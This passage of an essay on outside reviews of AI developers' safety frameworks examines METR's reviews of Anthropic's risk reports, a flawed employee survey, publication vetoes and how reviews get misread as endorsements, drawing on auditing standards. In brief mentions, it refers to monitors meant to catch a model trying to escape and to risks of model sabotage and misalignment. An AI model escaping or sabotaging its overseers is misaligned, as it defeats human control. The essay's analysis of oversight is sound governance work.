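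According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three have criticised the new programme and think its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access.

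thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, and a company can have good reasons to dismiss people who disclose its secrets. Even if OpenAI was right, employees who cannot tell what the researchers did wrong may decide to tell reviewers as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect by listing the subjects staff may discuss with an assessor without asking first. Homewood and colleagues recommend explanations of this kind, along with private interviews, anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In 2025 Anthropic let METR contact its employees privately, so a developer can allow such conversations while keeping some control over what the reviewer publishes.

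### Close enough to learn, distant enough to believe

The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for third-party assessments: to confirm a developer's claims, to add an independent method and to supplement the developer's expertise. A reviewer brought in to supplement expertise should work as closely with the developer as possible. A researcher who can ask an engineer why a training run went wrong will usually find the cause sooner than one who has to send written questions through the legal department.

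Confirming a claim also requires access, but months inside a company can make a reviewer less credible. She may come to share her colleagues' assumptions, hope for a job there or grow reluctant to criticise a safeguard she helped to improve. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which partly address these risks. A reviewer who depends on the developer for access also has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer doesn't pay her, and NPR found that evaluators face an imbalance of power because there are no uniform rules.

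Distance from the developer does not solve the problem by itself. SaferAI's raters could publish a low score without anyone's permission, but they could not check whether any developer kept its promises. A reviewer who works closely with the developer is clearly better for learning. She is also better for assurance than a distant reviewer who has seen nothing inside the company, provided that readers know the terms she works under and someone else can check her work.

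That check could work like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. An embedded team could spend several months finding faults and advising on how to fix them. A second team, appointed and paid by a common fund, would then get the same access for a short time and try to reproduce a few of the first team's findings, which it would choose itself. It would give no advice and would publish whether it got the same results. Because experts are scarce, a second team may for now be practical only for the most important claims, such as a developer's claim that its monitors would catch a model trying to escape.

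## How a review comes to be read as an endorsement, and how to prevent it

People can quote a reviewer's report as proof of something she never checked, even if she had good access and secure funding. Readers treat a review as an endorsement when they conclude that the reviewer vouches for the safety of a developer or a model. They can do this even with a critical review, since most will see only a headline or a line in a press release.

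METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (8 May 2026) is easy to misread as an endorsement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but did not think Anthropic's report contained adequate evidence for that conclusion.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

Anthropic worries that models that can do research and development on their own could speed up a technical field so much that they upset the balance of power within or between nations. If such a model also had dangerous goals, it might cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concentrates on AI research, which Anthropic understands best and treats as an "early proxy" for other fields. It argues that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, was far from able to automate all the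 work of a research field.

Anthropic could no longer use its automated tests to rule out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic needed a score below 0.6. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees, though METR had already questioned that survey in its March review.

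As in its earlier reviews, METR rated the case for each claim separately from its own agreement. These are its ratings for the three claims that carry the argument, from the later of its two versions:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
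| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The "Agree" in the last row depends heavily on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

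METR also objected to two steps in the argument. First, Anthropic had not shown that AI research would become dangerous before, say, automated weapons research did, although METR thought this was likely. Second, a model could speed up AI progress enormously without automating all AI research. If models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, Anthropic could truthfully report that research was not fully automated, even though the danger might already have arrived.

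Someone with room for one sentence could accurately write:

> METR agrees that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models pose a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and needed evidence from elsewhere to reach that view.

A press officer in a hurry might prefer:

> An independent review by METR has confirmed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's AI is very low.

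The second sentence has some basis, because METR did agree that a risk was very low. But a reader would think it covered every catastrophic risk from every Anthropic model, and would assume that Anthropic had proved its case.

### Sixteen employees and one question

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%.

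An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. A larger survey would not have solved this. Even if 1,600 employees had ticked that box, Anthropic would have known only that each put the chance between 0% and 50%. METR therefore treated the small sample as a minor issue and the missing lower options as a significant one.

The size of that range matters because of how the risk breaks down:

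P(catastrophe) = P(the model can replace researchers) × P(catastrophe, if it can)

Even if every employee privately put the first probability at 40%, the risk would be only 0.4% if the second probability were 1%. But Anthropic explained its "very low" rating by the model's limited abilities and gave no figure for the second probability, so the survey could show only that the risk was less than half of that unknown probability. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%, or letting employees enter any percentage.

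METR also doubted that employees can judge such things well. In its own earlier trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The form's wording may also have influenced the answers of Anthropic's staff. It opened with a statement that their answers would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and the table with the key question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

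Anthropic followed up only with the five employees who had not chosen the lowest answer, so the follow-up was far more likely to lower the estimate than to raise it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but nothing in them suggested that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them when it reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. More accurately, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

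The qualification about 50% then disappeared as well. SmarterX, a website that covers AI for business readers, wrote that none of the 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, though an employee could have thought this 45% likely and still been counted among them.

### Two versions of one review

METR wrote two versions of its review, as it had in March, and gave both to Anthropic on 27 April. The original covers the risk report as it then stood. The updated version covers the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it, by acknowledging the missing answer and restoring the word "modest" to the description of the survey question. Because of these expected revisions, METR dropped one significant and one minor issue from the updated version.

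The two versions therefore give different impressions of the same evidence. In the original, METR has a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the survey, while in the updated version it has none. METR recommends that readers use the original, and promises a further version if Anthropic's actual changes affect its opinion.

Publishing both versions of the review lets outsiders see what changed, but the updated one gives Anthropic credit for corrections it had only promised. Anthropic's page of policy updates, which runs to 26 May, does not mention a revised February report, though the company may have replaced the file without announcing it there. Until someone compares the files, a reader of the updated review could believe that Anthropic has fixed a sentence that is still in the report. METR could have avoided this by withholding the updated review until the revised report was public.

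### A veto that nobody used

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review, as it had for the March one. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR disclosed the right in an appendix.

An unused veto does not make this review less accurate, and a company that wanted only praise would hardly have allowed METR's criticism to appear. The veto is a bigger problem for readers who draw conclusions from a whole set of published reviews. If no published review has ever called a developer's risk high, a customer can't tell whether no reviewer thought it was high or the developer blocked the reviews that said so.

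The problem grows if a developer can hire several reviewers without telling anyone. Suppose its report is weak, so that any one reviewer has only a 30% chance of reaching a favourable view. If the developer asks three reviewers, whose views are independent, and blocks the unfavourable reviews, the chance that it ends up with at least one favourable review to publish is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The public would see one reviewer who approves and would never learn about the others.

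Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, journalists could have asked why. METR's pilot with four developers gave readers less protection. Its terms allowed a company to withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell from the published report whether a fifth company took part and left.

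A reviewer may also soften her wording because she knows the developer can veto it, even if the developer never does. Nothing in METR's review suggests that this happened, but it would be almost impossible for an outsider to tell.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now sets better terms for formal external reviews. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. But Anthropic has to commission such a review only if its report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and leaves out so much that an outsider could not judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. In other cases, the two sides agree on the terms themselves.

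### Other ways a review loses its limits

Retellings of the same review can also distort it in opposite directions. The news aggregator PulseAugur used a language model to summarise METR's March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, under a headline in which METR "finds" the risk low. FoxxeLabs' *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review* presented the same review as exposing dangerous behaviour. METR had assessed Anthropic's written argument rather than measuring the risk from scratch, and the "significant issues" it found were weaknesses in the argument and the evidence.

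Readers can easily assume that a review covers parts of a document the reviewer never assessed. METR noted that it had not reviewed the two sections of the February report on chemical and biological weapons. In one of those sections, Anthropic listed among its protections filters that block dangerous answers in real time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that these filters had not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where people rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anyone who thought METR had agreed with the whole report would have believed that an outsider had looked at those protections.

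People can also keep quoting a review after the developer has built newer models that it doesn't cover. METR limited its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and wrote that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that already existed. According to Webull, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had also raised its estimate for misaligned models in high-stakes situations to "low", and that it had an internal model that appeared to be even more powerful. A customer who quoted METR's May review in August would have been describing a lower risk than Anthropic itself did.

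Rankings can lead to a similar mistake, because people tend to assume that the top-ranked company passed. Anthropic received SaferAI's highest score, 34%. A company in that position could advertise itself as the top-rated developer for risk management without stating anything false.

Developers can use a reviewer's name in the same way. "Reviewed by METR" on the sales page for a new model would suggest that METR thought well of the model, even if its review was critical or covered a different model. The name is most useful to a developer when readers respect the reviewer but don't read the review.

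People also take silence as approval. Since April, Anthropic's trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not done so. The trustees may have been satisfied with the report, or they may not have acted yet. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep some of its evidence private, so readers can't conclude from the lack of a complaint in METR's review that the secrecy was justified.

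### How auditors word a conclusion

Accountants have long dealt with readers who want more from an audit than the auditor can give. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts, allows two strengths of conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to say directly, for example, that a company followed its policy in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states the conclusion negatively, writing that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the company departed from its policy.

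The negative form is honest but can be a weak claim. If a developer broke its rules in five of 100 decisions, a reviewer who examined ten at random would have a 58% chance of seeing no lapse, and could then truthfully write that nothing had come to her attention. For this reason the standard also requires her to summarise her procedures and to warn readers that they give substantially lower assurance than a full engagement.

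An auditor's report also separates responsibilities. The company makes a statement, and the auditor judges it against named criteria. An auditor can therefore give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company about to go bankrupt, if the accounts show how bad its position is. METR did two jobs that an auditor would normally keep separate. It judged whether Anthropic's report supported its conclusion, and it gave its own view of the risk. Both are useful, but an auditor asked only the first question would have had to say that the report did not support its conclusion, and nobody could have quoted that as agreement with Anthropic.

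Some reports carry a paragraph that restricts their use to specified readers. American accountants write SOC 2 reports on a technology company's controls for customers and others who know enough about the system to understand them. They can also issue a shorter SOC 3 report that anyone may read. A reviewer of a safety framework could similarly give a regulator a detailed private report and the public a short one. But a restricted-use paragraph can do little to limit who reads a review on a public website.

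Certification rules cover logos as well as wording. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, a company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, because customers might think the certifier had tested the product. The company must change its advertising if the certifier narrows the scope of the certificate, and stop using the mark if it loses the certificate. On the same principle, a developer could mention a review of its framework on its governance page but not in a model announcement.

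### What readers believe anyway

The audit expectation gap is the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do. In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), Brenda Porter surveyed auditors and groups of readers in New Zealand. She attributed 16% of the gap to auditors who did not do what existing standards required, 50% to duties that the public could reasonably expect but the standards did not include, and 34% to expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet.

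Clearer wording can help only with the last part. Suppose the public reasonably expects the reviewer of a risk report to look at the sections on biological weapons, and she did not. A more prominent note saying so would correct the misunderstanding, but those sections would still need to be reviewed, by her or somebody else.

Explanations may not change even unreasonable expectations. For *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012), Gold, Gronewold and Pott showed German auditors, financial analysts and students either a full audit report, which explained what auditors and managers were each responsible for, or just the opinion. The explanations did not narrow the groups' disagreement about the auditor's responsibilities. In a 2019 survey of 11,000 people in 11 countries by ACCA, an accountants' professional body, fewer than half could correctly identify what an auditor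 does, although companies have published audited accounts for generations. Hardly anyone outside the field has any experience of reviews of AI risk reports, so readers will probably understand those reviews no better.

### When seals and disclaimers backfire

A seal can mislead people if untrustworthy companies are more likely to seek it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman studied the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. He compared lists of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites by downloading their software and giving them email addresses to see how much spam followed. Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

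Edelman argued that TRUSTe issued its seal without checking much. The seal did little for honest sites with good reputations, but it brought dubious sites visitors who would otherwise have stayed away. He did not find this pattern for a Better Business Bureau seal that was harder to get. A badge that a reviewer offered after a quick reading of an AI developer's framework could have the same effect as TRUSTe's seal, because the developers the public trusted least would have the most to gain from it.

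There are few frontier developers and journalists watch them closely, so a bad developer could hide less easily than a bad website among hundreds of thousands. But customers also choose among many smaller companies that build products on frontier models, and an easily obtained badge could mislead them much as TRUSTe's did.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire in a different way, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in several jars after seeing them briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely sent the volunteers suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and the researchers told only some of the volunteers about this.

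| Advisers' incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

The guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough. Their advisers exaggerated more than advisers whose conflict was hidden, perhaps because they expected the discount or felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. The guessers ended up with less money than they would have if nobody had told them about the conflict.

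A reviewer differs from the adviser in the jar-of-coins experiment because she has a reputation to lose and others can check some of her work. METR's *Featured Research* page also states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access to models and free use of them. The experiment is still a reason to doubt that disclosure solves the problem. If a reviewer tells readers that the developer could have vetoed her report, they will probably not know how much to discount it, so it would be better to remove the veto.

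### Measures against misreading

METR's review rates the evidence and the conclusion separately. This is its most useful protection against being read as an endorsement, because without separate ratings an "Agree" would look like approval of the report. The protection fails when somebody quotes only the rating they like. METR could make that harder by including the reason in the rating, as in "Agree, on outside evidence".

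A reviewer should also list what she did not examine, and put the list near the top of the review. METR mentioned the unreviewed weapons sections in a footnote on the seventh page. It did better in its report on four developers, which it opened by stating that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. A reviewer can't list what a developer hid from her, however, and readers may skip the list, as the German experiment suggests.

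An expiry date would keep people from quoting an old review about a new model. Since Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, a review could lapse when the next report appears, or sooner if the developer starts to use a more capable model. But outsiders may not know about that model. Anthropic has promised an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but it makes that determination itself. A fixed date can also suggest that the conclusion is safe to rely on until then, even though a serious incident could overturn it at any time. A review could instead state the conditions under which it holds. Anthropic did this in its 2025 sabotage report, which, according to METR, claims to cover future models within a specified scope.

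A badge or a single score is the easiest part of a review to misuse, but without one, busy customers have no short answer, and some will turn to a ranking by somebody who knows less. A reviewer who gives neither should therefore write a one- or two-sentence summary that she would be content to see quoted in a newspaper.

She can then require the developer to use that wording. The contract would let the developer quote the summary in full or link to the review, and would forbid phrases such as "approved by" and "found safe by". The summary should not be open to negotiation, because the developer would have an interest in making it vague. Such a contract binds only the developer, so it would not have affected the headlines about METR's March review, which neither METR nor Anthropic wrote.

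A reviewer whom the developer misquotes needs the right to publish a correction immediately and without permission. Ideally the developer would have to attach the correction to the original claim, because a correction on the reviewer's own website will reach far fewer people than the claim did. A reviewer who hopes for access to the next model may still hesitate to embarrass the company over a small misquotation. Somebody else, such as a regulator or the head of an evaluators' association, could request a correction on her behalf.

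The reviewer should also publish the terms of the review, including who paid, what she could see, who could change the text and whether anyone did. METR published most of this. The coin experiment shows the weakness of relying on disclosure, but a competing reviewer or a journalist can use published terms to press for better ones, even if ordinary readers get little from them.

Finally, she should list the disagreements that remain, with the developer's answer to each. This gives readers something specific to follow up, such as Anthropic and METR's continuing disagreement about whether research could become dangerous before it is fully automated. If the developer promises a change, she should keep the disagreement on her list until she has seen the change, though both sides may be tempted to remove it sooner.

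### A model statement

The following statement applies these measures to an invented case that resembles METR's:

> Developer A's report does not contain enough evidence to show that Model M poses a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but we agree that it does, based on our own tests and three months of public use. We reviewed only the section on automated research, as it stood on 27 April. We did not examine the sections on biological and chemical weapons, the redactions, or any model more capable than M. Developer A disputes our view that research could become dangerous before models fully automate it. Developer A did not pay us. It could have asked us to remove confidential details but did not. This statement lapses on 31 July, or earlier if Developer A starts to use a more capable model. We do not certify or vouch for the safety of Developer A or its models.

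The model sentence puts the criticism before the agreement, so nobody can quote the agreement as a complete sentence without the criticism. METR's own summary puts the agreement first and the criticism after a dash, where an editor could easily cut it to save space. A publicist could still quote only the second half of the model sentence, but the quotation would start mid-sentence, and the reviewer could point to the missing words.

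### Whether a review makes a weak framework respectable

Some critics would say that better wording would not solve the problem, because a serious reviewer lends credibility to a framework simply by engaging with it. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, could support a strong version of this objection, though it criticises the frameworks of five developers and does not discuss outside reviews of them at length. The paper appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger of AI smarter than humans, but the three writers speak only for themselves.

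They compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who has to avoid the mines she can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones she cannot yet detect. They found that most frameworks attempt the first task and that the third is largely absent. None of the five developers estimated the total risk it was creating or stated how much it would accept. The developers also treated test results as an upper limit on what a model can do, when a test shows only that the model can do at least that much.

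Collman and colleagues insert missing words into developers' sentences to show how the wording hides uncertainty. Where Google DeepMind described protections for models that "pose" risks of severe harm, they specify that these are models the company has assessed to pose such risks. The original sentence leaves out the possibility that the developer wrongly assesses a model as harmless and so doesn't protect it. Rewording "15 employees put the chance below 50%" as "none of them believed it" hides uncertainty in the same way.

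The objection is that a reviewer who rates a framework's claims one by one accepts the developer's choice of questions. If the framework omits the most important dangers, she may mark every claim "Agree" without ever considering them. Her careful review would then make the framework look like serious risk management, and politicians may see less need to intervene. The chemical industry offers some support for this fear, since its programme seems to have protected companies' reputations while doing little to reduce their emissions.

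Collman and colleagues wrote about versions of the frameworks that developers have since replaced, but their main complaint still applies. Anthropic's newer policy requires an overall risk assessment and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risks. Yet in the February report, Anthropic rated its risks in words, such as "very low", and wrote that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" without quantifying the costs or the benefits.

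The best reply is that a review can make this complaint itself, as METR's partly did. METR rejected the "under 50%" answer as far too imprecise to support "very low", and asked for percentages. It also challenged Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be the first field to become dangerous. If METR had refused to take part, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's account of the survey, and would probably not know that one of the 16 employees had never answered the question.

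Collman and colleagues do not seem to want outsiders to stay away either. They ask developers to give numerical estimates in public, or at least to auditors and regulators in closed sessions. But they want those auditors and regulators to have the power to halt dangerous research, which METR lacks.

The reply is convincing only if the reviewer is free to reject the framework's questions as well as its answers. A compliance review doesn't give her that freedom, because she has to give a good result to a developer that follows bad rules. A reviewer who thinks the rules are dangerously weak should decline that job or insist on stating her opinion of them in the first paragraph. In an adequacy review, she can write that the developer has left out a danger, or that no evidence it could offer today would justify going ahead. If the developer won't let her publish that, she should withdraw and announce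 her withdrawal, which she can do only if the contract allows it.
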